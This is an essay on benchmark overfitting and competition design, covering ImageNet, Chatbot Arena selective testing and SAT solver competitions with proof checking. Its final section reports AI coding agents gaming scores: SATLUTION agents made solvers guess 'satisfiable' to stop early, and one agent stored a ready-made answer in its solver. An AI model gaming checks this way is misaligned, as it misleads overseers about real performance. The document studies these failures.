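Many researchers already tune on the test, and Fregonara and colleagues want them to admit it. For example, the official ImageNet code of PyTorch, a popular machine learning toolkit, keeps whichever version of a model scores best on the images used for reporting. In their experiments, rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test, but a model tuned this way has an unfair advantage over one that isn't. They mostly tried 30 random settings per run, and 100 in one extra check, which is much less adaptation than a research community can achieve over ten years.

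### Why rankings may survive when scores do not

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and the Kaggle study, published the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* in 2025. In an essay about the book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that the useful result of a benchmark is its ranking of programs. Accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets, but the ranking often does.

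The best evidence for this is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. They filled it with noisy material from the web and trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. If Hardt is right, organisers can trust a competition's ranking of methods, but they should be much more careful about announcing that a problem is 90% solved.

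This probably holds better for large differences than for small ones. In the study by Recht and colleagues, AlexNet was in 64th place on both tests, but the program that came first on the new images had been fourth on the old ones, only 0.4 points behind the leader. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas over leaderboard gains, cites evidence that the winner often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method. A prize for first place may therefore reward luck even when the ranking as a whole is sound.

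Hardt also thinks that rankings have become less reliable since language models became dominant. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and outsiders don't know how much of it resembled the test. A worse model can then win because its training data was closer to the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task before comparing them. Many benchmarks also now combine dozens of tasks into one ranking. Adding a weak model to such a benchmark can change the order of the strongest ones, much as an extra candidate can change who wins an election.

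Replacing the questions as models improve also has problems. In some "dynamic benchmarks", people keep writing new questions that current models get wrong, and developers then train on those questions. Hardt's group proved that progress under this scheme can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

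Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, gets new questions from its users every day. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each chatbot. On the usual scale, a chatbot that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their direct comparisons.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data from two million of these comparisons. They found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google had ten private versions between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

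How much a company could gain this way is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the process and found that testing 20 versions would add about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for only ten versions. Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of comparisons, so a gain of that size would hardly matter except between close rivals. Arena added that the bias disappears as new votes come in.

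Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the margins of error overlap and that the difference is noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the better of two scores is exploiting that noise. Arena's point about new votes is more convincing. If the published score keeps updating with votes cast after the company chose which version to publish, an advantage due to luck won't last long.

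If a company tailors a model to the people who vote on Arena, new votes can't correct the model's score. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of another model, the versions scored 1097 and 1059. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Whether Arena does that depends on whether its users want the same things as everybody else. Companies that test more versions also collect more user requests, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

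Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's additional training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. The gain looks like an artefact in the sense used here, although Arena rightly notes that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to human voters. Both parties have an interest in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

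Arena denied that it favours large companies and said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, but it promised some changes. For example, if a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, Arena will mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing any score.

Companies can also choose which benchmark results to publicize. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that comparisons between leading models have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, where developers highlight results on a selection of benchmarks. If a developer tests a model on thirty benchmarks and advertises the five best results, luck inflates those results in much the same way, and no single leaderboard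 can prevent this.

### Fewer datasets and fewer methods

Even a test with accurate scores can narrow what researchers work on. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined which datasets AI researchers used between 2015 and 2020. The sample was 43,140 papers, according to a later summary (Koch, 2023). Communities working on particular tasks concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets. Researchers often borrowed datasets made for other tasks, and a small number of elite institutions supplied much of what the field used.

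Some concentration is necessary, because researchers can't compare their methods without a common test. But it also means that a flaw in one popular dataset affects a large part of the field, and that a few institutions largely decide what counts as progress.

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue from interviews and computational analyses that benchmarking prepared the way for deep learning to dominate. By "epistemic monoculture" they mean a field in which nearly everyone pursues one approach, in this case building ever larger neural networks. They accept that this has brought incredible achievements, but think it has also kept AI from overcoming old problems such as high energy use and systems that nobody can explain.

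*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson's argument that when only record accuracy earns a prestigious publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". A new approach usually starts out worse than one that thousands of people have refined, so its first results earn no credit, even if ten years of work would make it better than the established one. Larger neural networks, by contrast, score higher quite reliably. After deep learning took off around 2014, several rival approaches faded quickly, including support vector machines, which classify data by drawing a boundary between categories. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to the narrowness of the tests. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* contrasts this with fields that rely on peer review and citation, where agreement forms more slowly and reflects several values.

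Researchers may have converged on deep learning because it works. It was unpopular before 2012. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts that many researchers considered deep networks impractical to compute and theoretically inelegant. AlexNet's ImageNet result changed their minds. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without such benchmarks the community might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, and might still not have accepted it. On this account, the benchmark overturned an older consensus that peer review had left in place.

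The evidence on overfitting supports this reply. AlexNet clearly beat the best earlier type of program on the new ImageNet images as well as the original ones, and deep learning succeeded in CASP's blind tests. Benchmarks also did not stop the field from changing direction later. Researchers in language technology dropped recurrent networks, their standard tool for years, once a newer design called the transformer did better. But recurrent networks and transformers are both neural networks, so this is weak evidence that a truly different approach would get the same chance.

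Koch and Peterson could accept all of this. A common test can help an outsider win and then make it harder for the next outsider to win, because most of the researchers and computers are now devoted to the winning method. Scores don't measure how good the abandoned methods would be with the same investment. They also can't justify converging on one method if we care about qualities the test ignores, such as whether anyone can explain a program's decisions. RNA structure prediction shows why it can be useful to keep working on alternatives. Researchers could only find out that deep learning had no advantage there because some groups were still using traditional methods.

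## How checkable answers support progress in satisfiability solving

CASP's organisers depend on laboratories for the correct answers. Organisers of Boolean satisfiability competitions need no such source, because solvers can output evidence for their answers that a much simpler program can check. A solver therefore can't win by giving wrong answers, and the organisers can set problems that nobody has solved yet.

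### What a satisfiability solver does

A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem consists of variables, each of which is either true or false, and clauses, each of which lists alternatives. In every clause, at least one alternative has to hold. Take these three clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y

Setting both x and y to true satisfies all three clauses, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding a fourth clause, "not x or not y", makes the formula unsatisfiable, because none of the four combinations of values satisfies every clause.

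Each additional variable doubles the number of combinations, so a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva report in *Assessing Progress in SAT Solvers Through the Lens of Incremental SAT* that solvers in the early 1990s could handle a few hundred variables at best. In many applications, solvers now routinely handle a few million. No known method is fast on every formula, but the formulas people need to solve are often much easier than the worst case.

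Engineers use solvers to look for faults in chips and programs. They translate the design into clauses, for example with one variable for each wire in a circuit, and add clauses stating that a particular fault has occurred. If a solver finds values that satisfy the whole formula, those values describe a counterexample, a case where the fault occurs. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the design is free of that fault. Van Gelder points out in *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations* that this shows only that the design has the property the engineers wrote down, and that it may have other faults.

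### How a program checks an "unsatisfiable" answer

Anyone can check a "satisfiable" answer by substituting the solver's values into the clauses. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no such values, and a solver with a bug could report it by mistake. The PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), the results page of a contest for a related kind of problem, warns that an "unsatisfiable" answer is not reliable. The organisers can only check whether some other solver found a solution.

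The SAT Competition deals with this by asking for a proof. A proof is a list of new clauses that ends in a contradiction, and a simple check shows that each clause follows from the earlier ones. To check a clause, a program assumes it is false and follows the consequences until two of them conflict. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives a two-step proof for the four clauses above. The first step adds the clause "x". If x were false, clause 1 would make y true, but then clause 2 would fail, so x must be true. Since x is true, clause 3 makes y true in the second step, and clause 4 fails. The four clauses therefore cannot all be satisfied.

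Most modern solvers can produce such proofs with little extra work. They use a method called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). Whenever a partial choice of values leads to a conflict, the solver learns a new clause that rules out the same mistake. The learned clauses, written down in order, already form a proof.

The checker can have bugs too. Van Gelder describes a checker called tracecheck that accepted or rejected certain proofs depending on the order of the alternatives in a clause. Its developers had apparently used it for years without noticing, probably because their own solvers never produced such proofs. Van Gelder concluded that people who write checkers should work independently of those who write solvers.

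Researchers later proved mathematically that certain checkers are correct. This is only practical for small programs, so they split the work in two. A fast, unverified program reads the solver's proof and adds hints about which earlier clauses each step needs. In the example above, the hint for the first step would be "1, 2". The verified checker then follows the hints without having to search. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) notes that the unverified program might even turn an incorrect proof into an acceptable one. That does no harm, because the verified checker compares the finished proof with the original formula. If it accepts the proof, the formula is unsatisfiable, even if the solver has bugs.

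### From optional to compulsory proofs

Researchers held three SAT competitions in the 1990s and have held one almost every year since 2002, sometimes called SAT Race or SAT Challenge. In 2005 they added a track for unsatisfiable problems in which solvers had to supply proofs. Van Gelder reports that only one solver had any success, and its proofs were extremely long. The cause turned out to be an inefficient procedure in the solver, and fixing it shortened the proofs by several orders of magnitude. More solvers succeeded in 2007.

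The early proofs spelled out every logical step, and Van Gelder's checker verified some larger than 1,600 gigabytes. Solver authors preferred to list only the learned clauses and leave the details to the checker. The SAT Competition (2013) made proofs compulsory in its tracks for unsatisfiable problems. Entrants could choose among several formats, and all chose one based on lists of clauses. The organisers settled on a single format the next year. In 2020 they extended the requirement to everyone in the Main track, the central event for solvers that run on one processor core.

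Checking was necessary in the 2020 competition, where it exposed faults in almost one in six of the 64 solver versions in the Main track. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers disqualified six versions for returning, as solutions, values that did not satisfy the formula. Four more produced invalid proofs and had to move to a track with looser rules. By 2024 the checkers found no wrong certificates, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024).

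Requiring proofs also has drawbacks. A checker may take as long as the solver did, or much longer, so the organisers give it 45,000 seconds, nine times the solver's limit. If it doesn't finish, the problem counts as unsolved even though the solver's answer may be right. This happened 44 times in 2024. The requirement can also discourage new techniques for which nobody has worked out how to write a proof. The 2026 competition has an Experimental track for these, but entrants must match the best solvers in the Main track to receive an award.

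Solvers that run on many cores are even harder to check, and the Parallel track does not require proofs of unsatisfiability. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes, describes two versions of the group's solver Mallob. One won the Parallel track, while the other, which checked its proofs as it ran, did much worse. The checked version also used a different internal solver, so checking may explain only part of the gap.

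The checking tools are useful outside the competition. Biere (2022), who has written several winning solvers, mentions that some industrial applications require proofs, such as the systems that keep trains off conflicting tracks. Mathematicians also use them. *Happy Ending* (2024) contains a computer-assisted proof that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. While the solver was still running, it sent its proof to a verified checker, so nobody had to store enormous proof files. Neural network verifiers have mostly lacked comparable proofs for their positive results.

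### The 2026 rules

The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* limits solvers in the 2026 Main track to 5,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory per problem. The track has 300 to 600 problems. Solvers written or tuned by AI compete for separate awards. Under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, entrants must publish their source code and a short description of their methods. They may not simply bundle solvers by different groups, and a single wrong answer or certificate disqualifies a solver.

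Each Main track team must also submit 20 problems that no earlier competition has used. At least ten of these must be hard enough that MiniSat, a well-known older solver, can't solve them within a minute, but easy enough that the team's own solver can solve them within an hour.

This rule keeps the competition supplied with new problems. In 2020, 27 contributors sent in 1,260 new problems on subjects such as cryptography, school timetables and baseball line-ups. According to Froleyks and colleagues, the organisers chose 300 of these and added 100 older ones. The organisers did not know the answers to 130 of the final 400. In a field without certificates, they would have to leave such problems out or trust the entrants.

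Each team knows the problems it submitted, so the competition is not a complete blind test. The organisers therefore limit how many problems they take from any one team, and in 2025 the limit was 20. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists a winner that solved 327 problems and a runner-up that solved 321. That gap of six is smaller than the limit, so a team's own problems could decide the result.

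The rule may also favour problems that current methods can already solve, since a team can't count a problem as suitable if its own solver fails on it. Panellists at a 2025 seminar for competition organisers saw this bias in many automated reasoning benchmarks, but they also said that asking entrants for problems has worked well, according to Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues in *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*.

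There is some direct evidence that the older problems don't distort the ranking. In 2020 the organisers ran an additional track that allowed solvers with stored answers, so they scored it only on new problems. The top solvers were the same as in the Main track.

### Scoring speed and failure together

The competition ranks solvers by PAR-2 (penalised average runtime), which is the average time a solver takes per problem, counting each unsolved problem as twice the time limit. Lower scores are better.

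Suppose that solver A takes 100 seconds on one problem and 4,000 on another, and fails on a third. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, its score is

(100 + 4,000 + 10,000) / 3 = 4,700

Solver B takes 4,600 seconds on each of the three problems, so it scores 4,600. B ranks higher, although A was faster on both problems it solved. The penalty rewards solvers that rarely fail, but speed can still outweigh an extra solution. Among satisfiable problems in the 2025 Parallel track, the winner solved 171 and the third-placed solver solved 172.

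The factor of two and the time limit are both conventions. A solver that takes one second on a problem instead of ten gains only nine points, while one that barely finishes a very hard problem within the limit gains at least 5,000. PAR-2 therefore mostly rewards progress on hard problems, and some users care more about the easy ones. Engineers at Amazon Web Services, whose computers the organisers use for the Parallel track, said in 2024 that the track's 5,000-second limit was too long for most of the company's applications. The organisers lowered it to 1,000 seconds the following year, but the Main track still allows 5,000.

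### Old solvers on new computers

Scores from different years are hard to compare because both the problems and the computers change. For *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) therefore collected 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, most of them competition winners, and ran them all on the same type of computer, with problems from six competitions between 2002 and 2022. Some source code was no longer on the web, so its authors had to search their old computers for it. Biere and colleagues also repaired the programs where necessary.

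Newer solvers did better on all six sets, with minor exceptions. Gains were small in most years, but performance jumped every three to five years. One jump came around 2005, when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching. Others came after 2016, partly from local search, which gives every variable a value and then repeatedly changes a few of those values.

Faster hardware can't explain the improvement, because all the solvers ran on the same computers. Overfitting could explain some of it, because developers test their ideas on problems from past competitions, which developers of older solvers could not do. But newer solvers also did better on the 2022 problems, which no entrant had seen in advance. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that all of them have a stake in the competition as entrants or organisers. They have published their solvers and data, so others can repeat the experiment.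 Their result covers the kind of task set in the competition, where a solver gets a single formula and more than an hour to solve it.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, 2020) compared the effect of better solvers with that of better hardware. They ran three old and three recent solvers on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems, and the table shows how many it solved.

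| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Recent solvers solved 77 to 106 problems on the old computer, slightly more than the 71 to 93 that old solvers solved on the new one. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware. However, much of the benefit came from combining the two. Grasp solved only three more problems on the new computer than on the old one, while MapleSAT solved 118 more.

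Fichte and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other problems or solvers. Most of their test problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often used this set to tune solvers, which gave the recent solvers an advantage. But the researchers also had to leave out very large modern problems, which the old computer could not have run, and recent solvers might have had a bigger lead on those.

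Neither study shows that the competition caused the progress. The biggest change in method, the move to clause learning, began with Grasp in the 1990s and became popular with Chaff in 2001, before the annual series started. The competition probably helped later ideas spread. In 2005, a solver that combined MiniSat with a separate program for simplifying formulas won by a big margin, and many later winners copied the combination.

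The open-source rule makes such copying easy. The 2022 winner built on the 2021 winner, which built on the 2020 winner, Kissat. The University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026) reports that in 2026 the organisers gave Armin Biere an award for solvers whose code had become the basis of many winners. But the rule may encourage the kind of concentration that Koch and Peterson found in machine learning. Twelve of the 22 solvers the organisers plotted for the 2025 Main track have "Kissat" in their names.

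### Gains that did not carry over

Many applications call a solver repeatedly on slightly different formulas, and the solver keeps what it has learned between calls. This is called incremental solving. Kochemazov and colleagues noticed that many tools still relied on MiniSat and Glucose, two solvers that were years old, so they tested whether competition progress had helped with incremental solving.

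They started from the solver that came second in 2020, because the winner, Kissat, could not work incrementally. They made its newer techniques easy to switch on and off, then built five versions that imitated leading solvers from 2016 to 2020. These versions did about as well as the originals on 1,550 Main track problems.

The researchers then put the solvers inside tools for two common tasks. One is maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), which means finding values that satisfy as many clauses as possible when they can't all be satisfied. The other is finding a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS), a group of clauses that can't all be true together but could if any one were removed. The researchers tested three MaxSAT tools, two of them versions of a program called RC2. The table shows the number of problems solved with three of the solvers.

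| Solver | Main track | MaxSAT (RC2-A) | MaxSAT (RC2-B) | MaxSAT (LSU) | MUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSat (2008) | 603 | 779 | 768 | 312 | 890 |
| Glucose (2013) | 666 | 790 | 826 | 317 | 933 |
| 2020 version | 978 | 741 | 695 | 312 | 893 |

The 2020 version solved 62% more of the competition's own problems than MiniSat did. In the MaxSAT and MUS tools, it was no better overall than MiniSat and clearly worse than Glucose. The 2016 version did best on average, but its lead over Glucose was negligible.

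The 2019 and 2020 versions differ only in local search and a closely related technique. Switching these on raised the number of Main track problems solved from 889 to 978, but worsened the average PAR-2 score in the incremental tests from 2,134 to 2,754. The Main track gain came entirely from satisfiable problems, while the number of unsatisfiable problems solved fell from 415 to 392. The change helped users with a single hard formula that has a solution but made the solver worse for many other users, and the competition's overall ranking could not show this.

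The experiment has limits. Kochemazov and colleagues did not tune the newer techniques for incremental use, and they ran local search at the start of every call. They expected the search to do no harm because it takes little time, but a more careful design might have done better. RC2 normally runs with Glucose, so its developers may have tuned it for that solver. The five versions shared one code base, so the result may not apply to solvers from other families. Biere and colleagues cite a later study of another incremental task, in which the newer solver CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin.

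Dutertre tested solvers from 2019 on problems from a different branch of verification. The newer solvers improved on MiniSat, but their order did not match the competition's, and the solver in second place on one list was seventh on the other. It seems that competition progress often carries over to other uses, but users can't rely on the competition's ranking to choose a solver for their own task.

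The competition has tried to reward incremental solving directly, through a track first held in 2015. Only six solvers entered the track in 2020, and the organisers disqualified two of them for wrong answers. Kochemazov and colleagues found that the track had too few problems and that most were too easy to separate the entrants. They asked for more attention to incremental solving in future competitions, but the 2026 list of tracks doesn't include one.

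## What happens when AI builds solvers for the test

Until recently, a team in the SAT Competition could try only as many ideas as its members had time to program. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise programs with little human help, have largely removed that limit. They can build hundreds of solvers and keep whichever does best, as long as a computer can score them automatically. Satisfiability suits them well because the score depends on running time and a small checker catches wrong answers. But the more solvers a team tries, the more likely it is to find one that scores well for reasons that matter only on the test.

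### Agents that improve existing solvers

Some systems give the AI little freedom. In *AutoSAT*, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a solver's heuristics, the rules of thumb it uses to decide what to try next. AutoSAT beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems but beat Kissat, a much stronger solver, on only four. AutoModSAT is a related system from some of the same researchers. Both systems start from a simplified solver and let the model change at most nine heuristics, according to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026).

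In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave their agents entire programs to change. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one AI model planned a change and another wrote the code. The new version first had to run on 115 easy formulas without crashing. The system then checked the new version's solutions and proofs on a larger set of problems with known answers. If the version passed, it ran on all 400 problems from the 2024 competition, and the agents got the results after about an hour. The researchers ran about 70 cycles.

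The agents also had written rules, such as a ban on optimising for individual problems. In an early trial of 20 cycles without these rules, seven cycles failed and eight produced much worse solvers. Some of the agents' changes made a solver stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable. The checks caught these guesses, but in a field where answers can't be checked, guesses like these might have raised the score.

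Yu and colleagues then ran their solvers on the problems from the 2025 competition, which the agents had never used. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400 problems. On the same computers, the winner of the 2025 competition solved 334 and the runner-up 331.

This is good evidence of transfer. Codel and colleagues list 184 of the 2025 problems as new and another 116 as older submissions that the competition had not used before, so answers memorised from 2024 could hardly have helped with those. Luck might have helped a little if the researchers picked their three solvers by their 2025 scores, because they would have been picking the luckiest of about 70 versions. By the formula for the best of many tries, this would add at most about 11 problems if the versions' results had a correlation of 0.75. The correlation is probably higher for versions of the same program, which would make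 the gain smaller, so luck alone is unlikely to explain a lead of 13.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Yu and colleagues ran it themselves instead of entering the competition. Green and colleagues describe SATLUTION as closed-source, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment, and the competition's open-source rule would have excluded it while it stayed closed-source. The 2025 problems came from the same competition, with the same time limit, so we don't know whether SATLUTION's solvers would help with incremental solving, where some earlier progress in the competition failed to carry over.

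Language models helped build AE-Kissat-MAB, the solver that won the Main track in 2025, although Yu and colleagues call that year's winners "human-designed". Ding, Luo and colleagues had used the models to improve an existing solver, Kissat. AE-Kissat-MAB was strongest on satisfiable problems, solving 173 while the runner-up solved 163, but it did not make the top three on unsatisfiable problems.

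SATLUTION's agents also came to favour satisfiable problems because of the score. At first they mainly saw how many problems each version solved, and they concentrated on unsatisfiable ones. The researchers withheld PAR-2, the competition's own score, until after the 33rd cycle because they feared the agents would find tricks to improve it. Once the agents saw PAR-2 and more detailed timings, they turned to solving satisfiable problems faster. Yu and colleagues found that gains on these problems counted slightly more towards the total. A human team might have noticed this too, but agents that get a score every hour can respond much faster.

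### A separate solver for each problem family

Green and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University went further and dropped the aim of building one solver for everything. In their approach, which they call "hyperspecialization", an agent writes a solver from scratch for a single family of formulas with a common origin, such as timetables or a certain kind of circuit. The solver may fail on formulas outside that family.

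They took their problems from the Global Benchmark Database, which contains 31,809 formulas from more than twenty years of SAT competitions, sorted into 189 families. For each family, they gave the agent a random 80% of the formulas and kept the other 20% hidden. The agent, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, had two hours of working time and could submit up to ten solvers for testing, but it received results only for the 80%. They ran three separate agents on each family, one for each of three proof formats. An average run cost $37 and took an hour and a half.

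For each family, the researchers picked the best of the three solvers by its score on the 80% of formulas that weren't hidden. They then compared this specialist solver on the hidden 20% with whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on the same 80%. The specialist's PAR-2 score was 12 times better on average, or 5 times better when both scores included the time for checking answers. These averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few enormous ratios. The specialist beat the past winner in 121 of the 189 families.

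The average hides very large differences between families. For each of five families, the table shows how the specialist that did best before checking performed on the hidden formulas. Ratios above 1 favour the specialist.

| Problem family | Ratio without checking | Ratio with checking | Solved by past winner | Solved by specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook placement | 11,000 | 7.4 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
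| Counting and matching puzzles ("sgen") | 3,900 | 261 | 4 of 26 | 26 of 26 |
| Rubik's Cube | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Scheduling | 0.83 | 0.88 | 52 of 87 | 39 of 87 |
| Boolean circuits ("agile") | 0.21 | 0.21 | 499 of 520 | 341 of 520 |

In the rook problems, a solver must determine whether n + 1 rooks fit on an n-by-n chessboard with at most one in each row. A person sees at once that they can't, because there are more rooks than rows. A general solver works only from thousands of clauses about true-or-false variables, and may have to rule out a huge number of arrangements. The specialised solver detects the chessboard structure in the clauses and uses the counting argument.

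It still has to turn that argument into a proof about the original clauses. The time limit was 600 seconds and a failure counted as 1,200, so the ratios imply that the specialist took about a tenth of a second per problem without checking and about 160 seconds with it. In another family, the specialist was 917 times better before checking and more than three times worse afterwards, because its proof was easy to write but slow to check. The figures with checking are therefore the relevant ones for users who need certainty.

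There are other reasons to read the headline figures with caution. The factor of 12 comes from choosing among three runs, which together cost about $110 per family. A single run improved the score by a factor of 4.4 on average. The average also gives every family equal weight, although the smallest has two formulas and the largest has 9,842. The rook family has 30 formulas, while the "agile" family, where the specialists did much worse than the past winner, has 2,597.

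### Which ranking the specialists won in 2026

Green and colleagues also write that a general-purpose solver built from over a hundred of their prototype specialists "won the SAT track" of the 2026 competition. SAtRes, the Karlsruhe group, names a different program as the Main track winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, which solved 276 problems.

Both statements can be true, because the claim about "the SAT track" does not concern the overall ranking. Green and colleagues themselves list satsuma-iter+kissat as the overall winner for 2026 and use it as one of their four past winners. "The SAT track" most likely means the ranking for satisfiable problems. The competition's official 2025 results rank Main track solvers separately on satisfiable problems, unsatisfiable problems and all problems, and the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* page calls these categories "SAT", "UNSAT"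 and "SAT+UNSAT". The phrase could also refer to one of the separate awards for AI-made solvers. The 2026 proceedings had not appeared when Green and colleagues wrote, so this reading remains an inference.

If the entry won the satisfiable ranking, the rook solver doesn't help much to explain the win. A satisfying assignment can be checked quickly, so the entry would not have needed the long checking time that the rook solver did.

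The winning entry and the solvers in the study are probably also different programs. The SAT Competition (2026) planned to close solver submissions on April 26, and Green and colleagues chose the AI model for their study in a pilot they ran in May. We therefore can't use the study's speed-ups to judge how good the entry was, or the entry's win to confirm the speed-ups.

### Artefact or progress

Whether a specialist's gain is real depends on which problems the user needs to solve. A company that checks the same kind of circuit every night wants a solver that is fast on that kind of circuit, so a specialist can be progress even if it doesn't work on other problems. Green and colleagues simulated when building a specialist would be worthwhile, counting the time the agents need. Once a user had more than 2,000 problems from a family to solve, some form of specialization was the best choice for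 most families, on every size of computer they simulated.

The hidden 20% is a fair test for this kind of user. Specialists showed little overfitting to individual formulas, scoring about as well on hidden formulas as on those the agent had seen. The median ratio between the two scores was 1.01, compared with 1.00 for the past winners, which the researchers had not trained on either set.

However, a new formula from a known family can still look different. One family of graph-colouring problems had a single formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, which happened to land in the hidden set. The specialist's score on that family was 10,000 times worse than the past winner's with this formula included, and 14 times better without it. Specialists handled such shuffling in many other families, so the problem was that the agent had never seen a shuffled example from this one.

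An AI model wrote the descriptions in the study's catalogue of solvers, which also includes a clearer example of a solver built for the test. One family of problems involves finding whole numbers whose cubes satisfy an equation. One agent stored a ready-made solution in its program, and the program solved none of the four hidden problems.

The split can't show how solvers perform on an unseen family, because every hidden formula has relatives among the formulas the agent worked with. In the closest thing to such a test, Green and colleagues ran each family's best specialist on all the other families. Most gave up at once, as the researchers had told the agents they should, and only 27 of the 189 specialists attempted problems from more than half of the other families. To find out whether a combination of specialists is good in general, one would have to build it from some families and test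 it on others.

The database consists of problems from past competitions, so a solver that combines specialists has an advantage whenever the organisers pick new problems from old families. Users whose problems come from those families also benefit, but the 2026 result doesn't show how well the solver would work on new kinds of problems.

Proofs don't show whether a solver works generally either, since they show only that an answer is correct. In the experiment across families, the checkers rejected answers for seven combinations of solver and family. Six rejections came from a bug in one of the checking tools. The seventh came from a bug in a solver for chip-wiring problems, which read its input in blocks of 64 kilobytes and lost a minus sign whenever one fell exactly at the end of a block. Catching errors like this is a good reason to allow programs that no human has read, as long as their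 answers are checked. But a solver that recognises only one type of formula passes the same check as one that works on every type.

Tests in real software give a better idea of which gains carry over. Green and colleagues built specialists for five existing systems and then ran them on new tasks. In two systems that check whether two circuits behave identically, the specialists beat the built-in tools even with proof checking, though in one of them they handled only eight of 16 new cases. The specialist for Kani, a tool that checks Rust programs, was about ten times better than past winners on hidden formulas but did worse than Kani's usual solver on a new Rust library. The usual solver completed all seven checks that needed a solver, while the specialist completed four and was slower on those the researchers could compare. This is partly because Kani normally uses incremental solving, which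 the specialists don't support. In Conda, which works out compatible versions of software packages, a newer built-in solver designed for that task was almost twenty times faster than the specialist on new tasks.

Green and colleagues found that the agents had built the specialists mostly by choosing suitable methods from the existing literature and programming them efficiently, not by inventing algorithms. The agents used at least forty strategies, some of which help with too few formulas for anyone to maintain them in a general solver. Many entrants in the field modify Kissat, so specialists that are cheap to build could still be valuable for keeping neglected methods in use.

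*Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) reports that an agent took about a month to write a solver for formulas that also contain linear arithmetic. The solver solved more problems than the winner of the matching category in that year's SMT-COMP, a competition for such solvers. The researchers can't rule out that the agent reproduced code from its training data, so it is hard to say how much credit it deserves. That may not matter to someone who only needs a fast solver, but it matters for a competition meant to reward new ideas.

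### Separate awards for AI-made solvers

For 2026 the SAT Competition created two subcategories, "AI-generated" and "AI-tuned", in each of the Main, Experimental, Parallel and Cloud tracks. These solvers follow the same rules and limits as others in their track. They can't win the regular prizes, but the best AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in each track receive separate awards. AE-Kissat-MAB, which won outright in 2025, would probably count as AI-tuned under these rules.

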